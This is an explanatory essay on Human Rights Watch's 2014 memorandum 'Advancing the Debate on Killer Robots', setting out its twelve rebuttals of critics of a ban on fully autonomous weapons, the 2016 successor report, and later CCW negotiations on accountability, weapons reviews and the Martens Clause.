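# Human Rights Watch's 2014 Memorandum "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots"

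## What the memorandum is and which critics it answers

Human Rights Watch's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) is a 27-page paper supporting a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, meaning a treaty that would prohibit these weapons before any army fields them. Human Rights Watch, an international advocacy organisation, wrote it with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School ("the clinic"), and it names no individual author. Human Rights Watch posted it on 13 May 2014, as diplomats in Geneva opened a four-day experts' meeting on what they call "lethal autonomous weapons systems". They met under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty through which states restrict particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus.

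Each of the memorandum's twelve sections states an objection to the ban, labelled "claim", then gives a "response" of a sentence or two and a longer "analysis". The analysis takes a page or two for most claims and about four pages for the second, on whether machines could obey the laws of war. The format suits a delegate who needs a ready answer when someone raises an objection, but it serves the critics less well. The text mostly calls them "one critic" or "two authors", leaving their names to the footnotes, and it summarizes long articles in a line or two.

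### The weapon and the rules of war

In the memorandum, Human Rights Watch defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and fires on targets after deployment "without meaningful human involvement". It wrote that such weapons did not yet exist, though precursors and military planning documents suggested that they might be developed. Armed drones are semi-autonomous and fall outside the definition because a pilot, perhaps thousands of miles away, still decides whether to fire.

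Which weapons the definition covers depends on the word "meaningful". In November 2012 the US Department of Defense had issued a directive with a wider definition, under which an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. Using that definition, Anderson and Waxman wrote in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that some autonomous weapons already existed, including the Patriot and Phalanx anti-missile systems and Israel's Iron Dome. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, agreed about the technology and quoted the same directive, but they classed human-supervised systems separately and so wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had got past the design stage.

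Human Rights Watch is not entirely consistent on this point either. Under claim 12, it describes the weapons as machines that fire "without human intervention". This is a narrower class, because a person who presses a button without understanding what the machine has chosen does intervene. The diplomats at the Geneva meeting had the same trouble. *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), an essay published two months later by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research group, describes serious discussion there alongside real confusion about what the participants were discussing.

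The legal argument depends on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, and mainly on three of its rules. All three appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher treat these rules as customary law, which binds the United States anyway.

- **Distinction** requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians.
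- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm it can be expected to cause is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
- **Precautions in attack** are the steps an attacker must take, so far as feasible, to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm, including in the choice of weapon.

Suppose a commander wants to bomb an enemy command post in a house at the edge of a town. Distinction means she needs good grounds for thinking it is a command post and not somebody's home. Proportionality means weighing the civilian deaths she expects against the military value of destroying the post. Suppose she expects the blast to kill five neighbours, the figure Schmitt and Thurnher use for a command facility. They note that five deaths weigh differently early in a war, when destroying the post may matter a great deal, and late in it, when the enemy is already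 in disarray. If she reasonably expected five deaths and fifteen people die for reasons nobody could predict, she has not broken the rule. Precautions mean sending a drone for a second look if she can spare one, using a smaller bomb if it would destroy the post, and calling off the strike if a crowd gathers next door. Most of the quarrel over autonomous weapons is about whether a machine could make such judgements, or whether a person could make them on its behalf some hours earlier.

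### From *Losing Humanity* to Geneva

The memorandum continues an argument that began in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch and the clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. They describe it as the first major civil society report on the subject. In its initial evaluation, the weapons appeared "incapable of abiding by key principles of international humanitarian law", and it called on governments to ban them.

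The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition coordinated by Human Rights Watch, began in April 2013 and had 51 member organisations in 24 countries by May 2014. In its founding statement, quoted in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the coalition demanded urgent action against robot weapons that could attack "without any human intervention". The memorandum is thus both a campaign document and a legal analysis, and Human Rights Watch had committed itself to the ban before answering the objections.

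Christof Heyns, a law professor who served as the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, gave the Human Rights Council a critical report on the weapons in May 2013. According to Human Rights Watch, he asked for temporary national bans and a high-level panel to work out an international policy. Almost 20 states expressed concern in the Council. The CCW's 117 states parties then agreed to hold informal talks in May 2014. Meanwhile, Human Rights Watch and the clinic also wrote a review of the Pentagon directive, a set of questions and answers, a paper on the need for new law and, in the same month as the memorandum, a separate report on human rights. That report is probably why none of the memorandum's twelve sections is about human rights law.

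### The critics

Most of the criticism the memorandum answers comes from two pairs of American writers. Michael Schmitt, alone or with Jeffrey Thurnher, provides wording for claims 1 to 4, 6, 7 and 9, and Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman provide it for claims 8 to 12. Only claim 5, on emotions, draws on neither pair.

Schmitt chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, where Thurnher, an army lieutenant colonel, also taught; both wrote in a personal capacity. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, replied directly to *Losing Humanity*. His chief complaint was that it did not clearly separate whether a weapon is unlawful in itself from whether somebody has used a lawful weapon unlawfully. Biological weapons, for example, are unlawful even against soldiers, while a rifle is lawful even though shooting a civilian with it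 is a crime. He thought most autonomous weapons, like rifles, would be lawful in themselves.

In their longer article, which builds on this, Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a system that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier may be lawful against a tank formation in a remote desert but unlawful on a road that carries civilian traffic. They call an outright ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". They also think it premature, and worry that it could lead to more civilian deaths if the machines turned out to be better than the alternatives at telling civilians from soldiers.

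Anderson and Waxman, two law professors writing for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, are harder to classify because they share much of the campaign's alarm but oppose a ban treaty. They call the view that it is too early to discuss the law and ethics of these weapons "shortsighted and faulty". They argue that automation arrives in small steps, such as a faster sensor or a shorter window for a human veto, so there will be no clear moment at which a weapon becomes autonomous and no stable line for a treaty to draw. They also argue that the states most likely to build the weapons would be the least likely to respect a ban. They would have the United States develop strict internal standards, discuss them more openly than it likes to, and let shared norms develop from there.

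Human Rights Watch quotes Anderson and Waxman under claim 8, that a ban is premature. The quotation is fair, since they warn against ruling out good technological outcomes in advance. But "premature" describes Schmitt and Thurnher's position better, and the memorandum has no separate section on the step-by-step argument, which Anderson and Waxman rely on heavily in their case against a treaty.

Human Rights Watch gives the remaining critics less attention. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked on building ethical constraints into a robot's control software. Human Rights Watch cites him for the idea that machines would be free of fear and anger and could take in more information faster than a person, and quotes his admission of "daunting problems". Benjamin Kastan, in a 2013 law journal article, expected lawyers and injured parties to work through existing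 law as cases arose, without a new treaty.

Armin Krishnan is a critic under claim 10 because he proposed in a 2009 article to allow defensive autonomous weapons, restrict offensive ones and prohibit a few kinds outright, such as self-replicating robots. Human Rights Watch also quotes his book of the same year under claim 5, to support its own argument about the human reluctance to kill.

*Reflections on the Chatham House Autonomy Conference* (Scharre, 2014) describes a conference that Chatham House, a London policy institute, had recently held. Human Rights Watch took from Scharre's post the example of attacks on mobile launchers carrying nuclear missiles as a possible lawful use of killer robots. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had sent representatives to the conference and published their comments on his account.

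According to Acheson (2014) in *Meaningful deliberation*, a daily bulletin for a peace group, all three legal scholars on the panel at the Geneva meeting argued that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons would comply with it better than human soldiers do. Several delegations and campaigners disputed both points the next day.

### The twelve claims and the three requests

The Martens Clause, mentioned in the table, is a treaty provision that keeps people protected by the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies.

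| No. | Critics' claim | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing humanitarian law is adequate, so a new treaty is unnecessary. | A treaty would clarify the law and also reach development and production. |
| 2 | Better artificial intelligence might allow compliance with distinction and proportionality. | Reliable compliance will probably never come. |
| 3 | The weapons are not unlawful in themselves, because some uses would be lawful. | Narrow hypothetical cases do not legitimise them. |
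| 4 | The duty to take precautions would confine them to cases where they are the most humane option. | Some users would disregard the duty. |
| 5 | Machines would be free of the emotions that lead soldiers astray. | They would also lack compassion and the reluctance to kill. |
| 6 | Existing law can settle who is accountable. | For unforeseeable acts, probably nobody would be. |
| 7 | The Martens Clause does not restrict the weapons. | It applies, and it weighs in favour of a ban. |
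| 8 | A ban is premature, since technology may solve the problems. | Waiting risks serious harm and may leave it too late. |
| 9 | A ban would sacrifice military and humanitarian benefits. | The dangers outweigh them, and machines should not decide who dies. |
| 10 | Regulation would work better than a ban. | A ban is easier to enforce, leaves less room for misuse and carries more stigma. |
| 11 | A ban is unrealistic. | Past treaties and growing support suggest otherwise. |
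| 12 | A ban on development would hold back useful technology. | It would not touch civilian robots or semi-autonomous weapons. |

The claims overlap. Under claim 10, the memorandum repeats much of its answer to claim 4, that some armies will cheat and others will be tempted in a crisis. The doubts about technology under claim 2 also support the answers to claims 6, 7 and 8. A reader not persuaded by the answer to claim 2 will therefore find several of the others weaker too, though not the moral objection, which appears a little oddly under claim 9.

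Human Rights Watch and the clinic asked governments to work towards an international instrument prohibiting the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. They also asked for national policies in the meantime, including moratoria on the same three activities. Finally, they asked CCW members to agree in November 2014 to move their talks into a formal group of governmental experts the following year, with the aim of negotiating a protocol, the CCW's name for an added treaty on one type of weapon.

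### The 2016 successor

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) updates and expands the memorandum, and was again produced with the clinic and timed for a CCW conference in Geneva. It names its contributors, which the memorandum did not. Bonnie Docherty, who held posts at both institutions, was the lead writer, and three of the clinic's students made major contributions. The memorandum's twelve claims became sixteen "contentions", each with a "rebuttal". The first eight concern the dangers of the weapons, legal and then non-legal, and the other eight concern the case for a ban. Eleven of the old claims remain, often with whole paragraphs unchanged, and five headings are new.

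Contention 5 adds human rights law. Police might use the weapons against protesters or suspects outside armed conflict, where the right to life permits killing only as a last resort to protect life. Contention 6 separates the moral objection from the discussion of military benefits, with distinct arguments about judgement and empathy, human dignity, and moral agency.

Contention 10 concerns weapons reviews, the legal checks that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires of states before they adopt a new weapon. Critics had argued in the CCW debates that an unlawful robot would fail its review. Human Rights Watch replied that fewer than 30 states were known to have a review process, and that there was no known example of a state halting a weapon because it failed one. The second point is doubtful, because Anderson and Waxman, whose paper the memorandum cites repeatedly, had written three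 years earlier that Pentagon lawyers rejected several proposed weapons, including blinding lasers. The low number of states known to review weapons is the better argument, and it holds even if the second point is wrong.

Under Contention 12, Human Rights Watch answers the view that human control over design and deployment is enough. The memorandum had touched on this under claim 2, where it distinguished deciding to deploy a weapon from deciding to attack. By 2016 "meaningful human control" had become a common phrase in diplomatic discussions, and Human Rights Watch insisted that this control must cover each individual attack.

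Contention 14 is also new. Some states had said they could not negotiate without a definition. Human Rights Watch replied that most states already agreed on the core idea, a weapon that selects and engages targets without human control, and that negotiators of the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had all left the exact definition until late in the talks. This is a good answer to diplomats who want the definition first, but a weaker one to Anderson and Waxman, who doubted that there was a line to find.

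The last two contentions restate earlier claims in a new order. Contention 15 repeats claim 12 but replaces the loose phrase about "human intervention" with "meaningful human control". It also adds that banning development would stop states from converting civilian technology into weapons. Contention 16 repeats claim 11 and adds the objection that states would refuse to join a ban or would join and break it. In reply, Human Rights Watch pointed to the membership of earlier treaties and general compliance with them.

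In 2016 Human Rights Watch dropped Claim 4, on precautions, without explanation. The omission is odd because Schmitt and Thurnher had called the duty to choose the least harmful weapon "the key to the controversy". Human Rights Watch also dropped its call for moratoria, which in 2014 had been one of its three requests and a possible first step towards a treaty. It asked instead for national laws or policies that prohibit the weapons outright, and it still asked the CCW for a formal expert group. Heyns, who had proposed the moratoria, had by then called for a ban himself.

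## The legal arguments: existing law, accountability and the Martens Clause

Five of the memorandum's exchanges (claims 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7) are mainly about how to read legal texts. In them, Human Rights Watch argues both that fully autonomous weapons probably break existing law and that existing law does not deal with them, so states need a new treaty. Both can be true of different uses of the weapons, but the memorandum often switches between the two arguments without notice.

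### Whether existing law is enough

On claim 1, critics start from the fact that humanitarian law applies to weapons generally. An army that attacks a town with a machine it knows cannot tell civilians from soldiers breaks the rule of distinction, with or without a treaty on robots. Schmitt and Thurnher think the only legal question left is whether a given system complies with existing rules. *Autonomous Weapons*, a law journal article subtitled "How Existing Law Can Regulate Future Weapons", reports that most major military powers oppose new rules on the same ground.

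Human Rights Watch answered that a treaty would clarify the law. Governments would no longer have to judge each system case by case, and they would more readily obey and enforce a rule they understood. This argument is reasonable, but it does not support a ban, which would forbid even the uses that Schmitt and Thurnher think lawful. A ban would therefore change the law as well as clarify it, and that change needs a different defence.

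The point about development and production is stronger. Humanitarian law mostly governs how armies use weapons in war, and an army doesn't break the rule of distinction merely by possessing a weapon. A treaty could prevent the weapon from being produced, and so from spreading to armies or armed groups with little regard for the law. Human Rights Watch listed five kinds of weapon for which states had already added special treaties to existing law: cluster munitions, antipersonnel mines, blinding lasers, chemical weapons and biological weapons. The blinding-laser protocol fits this point poorly because it covers only use and transfer.

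The disagreement over existing law has continued since the memorandum. In 2021 the clinic wrote in *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* that states agreed that humanitarian law applied to the weapons but disagreed about whether it was adequate. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, the formal body that the memorandum had asked for, adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Delegates discussed it the following week, and an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records their positions. Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply. Austria wanted a treaty, partly to avoid "a myriad of national approaches", an argument close to the one Human Rights Watch made in 2014.

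By November, calls to "clarify" existing law had become a way to limit a new treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft at the CCW's review conference under which a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". States finally agreed to "elaborate" an instrument but left its legal status open.

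The argument about production was more successful for a while. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft that the expert group had provisionally agreed by December 2025, included a duty not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer certain autonomous weapons. The duty covered only weapons that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law), with an exception for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures. If Schmitt is right about the technology, the duty would cover few weapons.

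### Weapons reviews

Existing law does partly cover development, though, and the critics later made a better argument than the one Human Rights Watch had answered in 2014, based on the weapons reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. States must review a weapon from its "study" and "development" onward, so if every state did this honestly, no unlawful robot would reach the battlefield. The idea had wide appeal in the early CCW talks. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, linked Article 36 to a general agreement in the talks that states should prevent the use of systems that cannot comply with the law. Article 36 (2016), a British campaign group named after the provision, noted that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had welcomed many states' recognition that reviews are important.

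In 2016 Human Rights Watch complained that few states were known to hold weapons reviews, and it raised other problems too. Some states have not joined the protocol, and lawyers dispute whether customary law requires those states to hold reviews. Nobody monitors the results, and two states could review the same weapon and reach different conclusions. Reviews also cover only use in war, so they would not consider whether police might use the weapon against protesters.

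Most of these are reasons for more and better weapons reviews, and would support a treaty on reviews as well as a ban. Human Rights Watch anticipated this objection and replied that reviews need improving for all weapons, so states should discuss them elsewhere. That reply concerns where to discuss reviews and leaves open whether better ones would work.

Human Rights Watch has a more serious argument about software, although the 2016 text touches on it only briefly. In a review, lawyers assess a weapon as it is at the time. A rifle stays the same afterwards, but a targeting program may change because engineers update it or because it adapts in the field, so the version in use may no longer be the one the lawyers approved. In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS addressed this by recommending that states also review any modification that significantly affects how a system identifies, selects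 and engages targets.

The September report left out that recommendation. According to the United Nations transcript, France listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States said that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to hold them. States also disagree about the basic duty to review new weapons. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, addressed the paragraphs that use the word "must", including the one on legal reviews, hours before the report was adopted. According to another United Nations transcript, it accepted them only as a description of duties that each state already had, and not as settled customary law. Parties to the protocol must review new weapons, but whether other states must do so is contested, and states have not agreed on what to do about a weapon that changes after its review.

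### Deserts and missile launchers

Claim 3 concerns whether the weapons are unlawful in themselves. A weapon is unlawful in itself if it is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering, but not if there are realistic settings in which a commander could use it lawfully. Schmitt's observation that some battlefields contain no civilians is therefore enough for the weapons to pass this test. Scharre's example of mobile launchers with nuclear missiles also shows why somebody might badly want such a weapon, since millions of lives could depend on finding the launchers. By 2016 the critics' examples also included robotic submarines and the interception of rockets in flight.

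Human Rights Watch did not dispute any of these cases, but replied that one can "almost always" construct a lawful use for a condemned weapon. It cited cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Before states banned them in 2008, their defenders said that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an unpopulated desert. But armies used them widely in populated areas, and Human Rights Watch later gave Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006 as examples.

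Human Rights Watch thereby concedes the legal point. If a desert strike would be lawful, the weapon is not unlawful in itself, and misuse elsewhere does not make it so. Human Rights Watch predicts that armies which own the weapon will also use it elsewhere. Such a prediction is a good reason to ban the weapons by treaty, and states banned cluster munitions without first agreeing that every past use had been a crime. But it does not show that the weapons are already illegal, which is the issue in claim 3 as Human Rights Watch worded it.

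The prediction is more convincing for some weapons than for others. Nothing in a cluster bomb keeps it away from a town, so only its users' restraint could do so. The designers of an autonomous weapon can build in some limits, such as a boundary beyond which it will not fire, and the December 2025 draft would have had states confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. Human Rights Watch had argued in 2016 that a repressive government or an armed group could alter or override the programming. That is plausible for a small drone but less so for a ship's anti-missile gun such as the Phalanx, which is already an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition and is of little use for attacking a town.

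Human Rights Watch has since moved some way towards the critics on this. In a statement to the expert group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), its representative Bonnie Docherty praised a draft that combined prohibitions with regulations and asked negotiators to extend the prohibitions to systems that target people. Such a treaty would regulate, rather than ban, a machine that hunts tanks in an empty desert.

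### The duty to choose the least harmful weapon

Schmitt also thought the law would limit the use of autonomous weapons through the duty to take precautions in the choice of weapon. Suppose a commander can destroy a radar station with either a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one, and expects the autonomous drone to kill more civilians. She must use the piloted one. On this reasoning, an autonomous weapon is lawful only where no other available weapon would achieve the objective with less harm. If the autonomous drone were likely to kill fewer civilians, the same duty would favour using it, but a ban would prevent her from doing so.

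Human Rights Watch replied that some users would disregard the duty, including both those with little respect for the law and those who normally obey it but might break it in a desperate situation. One objection is that a government willing to disregard the duty may also disregard a ban. This is hard to answer for habitual lawbreakers, unless the ban keeps the technology out of their reach altogether. The objection is weaker for armies that normally obey the law, because a state that honours a ban in peacetime has no autonomous weapons in store when a crisis comes, and building them takes time.

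The memorandum does not address a weakness in the rule. The duty covers only "feasible" precautions, and Schmitt's formulation compares the weapon with "other available systems". An army that has bought mainly autonomous drones has few other systems available, and a piloted drone also becomes unavailable if the enemy jams its radio link. An army could therefore obey the rule in every attack and still use autonomous weapons most of the time. This would have been a better reply than the one about lawbreakers, because it accepts the critics' assumption that armies obey the law.

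### Who answers for a mistaken strike

To illustrate claim 6, suppose an army sends an armed autonomous drone to find rocket launchers along forty kilometres of road. The drone did well in its tests, and the officer who launches it has no reason to doubt it. On the second day it destroys a truck carrying a well-drilling rig and kills the two men in the cab. The rig's folded mast looks a little like a set of launch tubes, but any soldier with binoculars would have seen what the truck was.

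Prosecuting the drone would make no sense. A crime requires an act and a state of mind, usually intent, and the drone carried out the act without any state of mind. International courts try human beings, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer would be pointless.

Human Rights Watch accepts that the officer would be guilty if she had meant to kill civilians or had launched a weapon she knew to be unsuited to that road. Otherwise prosecutors would have to rely on command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes if they "knew or should have known" of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits badly here because the drone has committed no crime in the legal sense, the officer had no warning, and she has nobody to punish afterwards. Human Rights Watch added in 2016 that, even with a warning, she might not have been able to stop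 the attack if the radio link was down or the drone acted too fast.

The programmer is in a similar position. He would be liable if he had deliberately built a machine to commit war crimes, but neither he nor the testers foresaw this error. The memorandum cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compared blaming programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

That leaves a civil suit against the manufacturer. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government in some situations, but not over discretionary decisions or the armed forces' combatant activities in wartime. American courts have extended this immunity to military contractors, so a company that builds the drone to the government's specifications, without deliberately misleading the military, is generally immune too. Even without that immunity, the dead men's families would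 have to pay for a lawsuit and technical experts in a foreign country.

In Schmitt and Thurnher's view, the law should judge the human's decision about how to program the drone and when to launch it, rather than the drone itself. An operator who sends a system that cannot distinguish civilians into an area where civilians and fighters mingle has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack, so there is no need to invoke command responsibility. Criminal law has never punished honest accidents, so by this standard the officer in the example is innocent, like an officer whose guided missile hits a house because a fin has jammed.

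This answers most of claim 6 well, but not all of it. If a soldier had fired on a plainly civilian truck, a court could have tried him, but when a drone causes the same deaths, there is no one to try. That gap is real but narrower than the "potentially insurmountable" one in the memorandum, and it narrows further with experience. If the army sends the same model down the same road a week later without correcting the fault, "should have known" becomes much easier to prove.

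Claims 2 and 6 are also in tension. In claim 2, Human Rights Watch says the weapons would probably never comply reliably with the law, and in claim 6 it says commanders could not foresee the weapons' unlawful acts. But a commander who uses a weapon known to be unreliable around civilians can foresee the harm to them well enough. Human Rights Watch could reply that the commander foresees errors in general but not the particular error. That distinction may matter for command responsibility, but it matters much less for a charge of indiscriminate attack.

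Anderson and Waxman rejected the premise that there must always be somebody to hold accountable. They thought it would be wrong to give up machines that reduced civilian deaths overall for the sake of an "a priori principle". Human Rights Watch and the clinic devoted a report to accountability, *Mind the Gap* (2015), and replied in *Making the Case* that accountability deters future crimes, gives victims redress and is itself a legal duty. They also considered a no-fault scheme, in which victims would need to prove only their injury, not a defect in the weapon. They doubted that many governments would adopt one, and said that compensation without blame is not full accountability.

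The memorandum's list of possible defendants omits the state that sent the drone. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and can owe compensation for violations. Goussac (2021), writing for SIPRI, treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as part of the existing legal limits on autonomous weapons. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, went further in her 2016 article *War Torts*. She agreed that autonomous weapons could do things that look like war crimes without anyone acting wilfully. But she thought a successful ban unlikely and proposed making states liable for the harm instead. Such liability might be worth more than a trial to the families of the two men, but it would not punish anybody, and a state that denies the violation could still refuse to pay.

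In 2026 governments were still arguing about the accountability gap. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that some states want new rules because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. The group's December 2025 draft affirmed that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and called for investigations and a responsible human chain of command. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the affirmation about responsibility but insisted that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. In September France still listed the practical side of accountability as unresolved. Ruling out the drone as a defendant does not settle who is responsible in the case of the drilling truck. A treaty could settle that without banning any weapons, either by assigning responsibility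 to the person who launches the weapon or by making the state liable.

### Three readings of the Martens Clause

The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed the Martens Clause at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. It gave people who resisted an occupation something to appeal to where the new regulations did not mention them. Versions of it now appear in the Geneva Conventions, Additional Protocol I and the preamble of the CCW. Lawyers agree that the clause is important but disagree about its legal effect.

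Schmitt and Thurnher read the Martens Clause as a "failsafe mechanism" for cases that no other law covers. They think such cases are rare, since the general rules of humanitarian law cover every weapon. They see an "exceptionally low" chance that an autonomous weapon would satisfy all the other rules and still violate the clause. In a 2018 report on the clause, Human Rights Watch described a related narrow view, on which the clause only confirms that customary law still binds states on matters that treaties don't cover. It objected that this reading gives no effect to the clause's words about humanity and public conscience.

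Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist, treated the Martens Clause as a guide to interpretation. In his view, when a rule of humanitarian law is in doubt, lawyers should choose the reading that best fits humanity and public conscience. Lawyers disagree, for instance, about whether to judge the proportionality of a robot's attack when the commander launches it or when the robot fires. Cassese's approach might favour the moment of firing, since that is when civilians are at risk.

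On the boldest view, the Martens Clause is an independent standard, and a weapon that offends humanity or public conscience is unlawful even if it satisfies every other rule. An American tribunal at Nuremberg called these principles a "legal yardstick" for cases that specific provisions do not cover. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) noted that Judge Shahabuddeen took a similar view at the International Court of Justice in 1996, but he was writing in dissent. The ICRC acknowledged in 2018 that lawyers were still debating whether the clause is a binding yardstick or an ethical guideline.

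Every interpretation of the Martens Clause requires someone to decide which cases are "not covered". Human Rights Watch says that fully autonomous weapons are "at best only generally covered", because no treaty deals with them specifically. Taken literally, this reasoning would make almost any new weapon an uncovered case. However, the ICRC's commentary on the protocol gives it some support, describing the clause as a "dynamic factor" that applies regardless of later changes in technology.

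In the memorandum, Human Rights Watch first treats the clause as an independent standard, saying that a weapon in conflict with either principle is "arguably unlawful". It then relies on Cassese's reading as a minimum. To show that the weapons are already illegal under the clause, it needs the independent standard, the most disputed of the three readings, and must also show what the public conscience demands. Cassese's reading can help settle an unclear rule on the use of weapons, but it cannot produce a ban on development and production, because it needs an existing rule to interpret and humanitarian law has no general rule against making weapons.

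The memorandum calls for a new treaty, and none of the three readings of the Martens Clause is necessary for that. States can ban a weapon because they find it inhumane, and they banned blinding lasers without agreeing that the weapon already broke the core rules. Here the clause serves as a moral argument to lawmakers, with a long history in law. It also overlaps with other claims, since Human Rights Watch says that the weapons offend humanity because they could not adequately protect civilians (claim 2) and because they lack compassion (claim 5).

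The GGE on LAWS repeated the Martens Clause almost word for word in its December 2025 draft, directly after affirming that humanitarian law applies fully to the development and use of these weapons. Governments could accept that paragraph whether they think the general rules leave no gap or think public conscience already condemns the weapons.

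## Predictions about machines and studies of soldiers

Much of the legal case for a ban depends on a prediction that fully autonomous weapons would kill civilians whom a soldier would have spared. Human Rights Watch makes this prediction under claim 2 and supports it under claim 5 with evidence about how soldiers behave. Under claim 9, it adds reasons for a ban that would mostly hold even if the prediction were wrong.

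### Telling a fighter from a civilian

Fighters in many modern wars wear no uniform, so a soldier deciding whether to shoot must often work out what somebody intends. Human Rights Watch argued that this requires reading clues such as tone of voice, facial expression and body language. It said people can do this because they identify with other people, while machines "must be programmed in advance". It accepted that sensors and processing would improve but doubted that these improvements would be enough.

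Schmitt and Thurnher replied that sensors could already measure an object's shape, speed and material, listen to it, intercept its communications and watch it for long periods. They admitted that software for recognising gestures and intentions was at an early stage. But armies already attack without seeing anyone's face, as when a pilot fires a missile at an aircraft too far away to see.

They also gave examples of people misidentifying aircraft. In 1994, American fighter pilots flew close past two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack.

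Machines have also made fatal errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot systems misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as enemy missiles. The crews did not catch the errors, and three airmen died. A few disasters cannot show whether people or machines make more mistakes, and aircraft are easier to classify than people in a street.

The phrase "must be programmed in advance" describes software in which an engineer writes a rule for each situation. Engineers now build most image-recognition systems by training a model on many examples, and the model can respond to scenes that nobody described to it. Models trained this way were already winning image-recognition contests in 2012, two years before the memorandum. Training weakens the argument that a programmer would have to foresee every case, but a trained model can still fail on scenes unlike its examples, and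 its makers cannot list those scenes beforehand. An enemy has good reason to look for them, and a trick that fools one copy of the model will probably fool every copy.

Schmitt and Thurnher insist that the law cannot demand more of machines than of people. An attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one, but on their reading this rule applies only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Someone would have to express that degree of doubt as a number in the software, which Schmitt thought "theoretically achievable". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) takes up the same defence, arguing that critics misunderstand the principle and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

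Tests could answer most of these questions. Claim 2 would be wrong about distinction if a machine distinguished fighters from civilians more reliably than trained soldiers did, in realistic conditions and against an enemy trying to deceive it.

### The reasonable commander

Proportionality is harder because it requires comparing unlike things. The US military already has a procedure for estimating civilian casualties, which accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher see "no question" that a machine could do something similar. But the procedure does not determine whether the expected deaths are excessive. A commander decides that by weighing them against the military advantage, which changes with the situation.

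They suggested that a human could set beforehand how much civilian harm the weapon could accept for a given target. In intense fighting, for instance, a commander might let it accept one expected civilian death for each enemy tank. Later software might raise the limit for a concentration of tanks, or adjust it according to whether a tank was heading towards the front or away from it. They did not expect machines to make robust assessments of military advantage on their own any time soon.

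Human Rights Watch replied that a machine able to quantify civilian harm and military advantage would still be unlikely to weigh them properly. The usual test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack, a standard Human Rights Watch took from the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor. What is reasonable depends on circumstances that nobody can fully describe in advance, and it involves ethics as well as calculation. Anderson and Waxman had similarly called proportionality partly a technical problem and partly an ethical problem of assigning weights.

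Both sides quote the same ICRC commentary, which calls proportionality a question of "common sense and good faith". Human Rights Watch takes this to mean that a machine cannot judge proportionality, since it has neither quality. Schmitt and Thurnher take it to mean that the commander's number need not be exact.

The disagreement is over whether the standard applies to the attack itself or requires somebody to have exercised judgement. On the first reading, a court can ask whether a reasonable commander would have done the same, and good enough software could pass. On the second, no record of well-chosen attacks would be enough. Human Rights Watch uses both versions. It predicts that the weapons would probably never comply "reliably", which better technology could prove wrong. It also objects that a machine lacks "genuine human judgment", but this is closer to a definition, so no improvement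 in the machine would answer it.

### Launching is not attacking

Schmitt and Thurnher think the second version causes no difficulty because people will still make the subjective decisions, though they will make some of them earlier, when they set the weapon's limits and choose where to send it. Human Rights Watch anticipated this argument and answered that deciding to deploy a weapon is not equivalent to deciding to attack. The commander at launch has to rely on the makers' predictions about conditions that may change, and nobody exercises judgement when the weapon fires.

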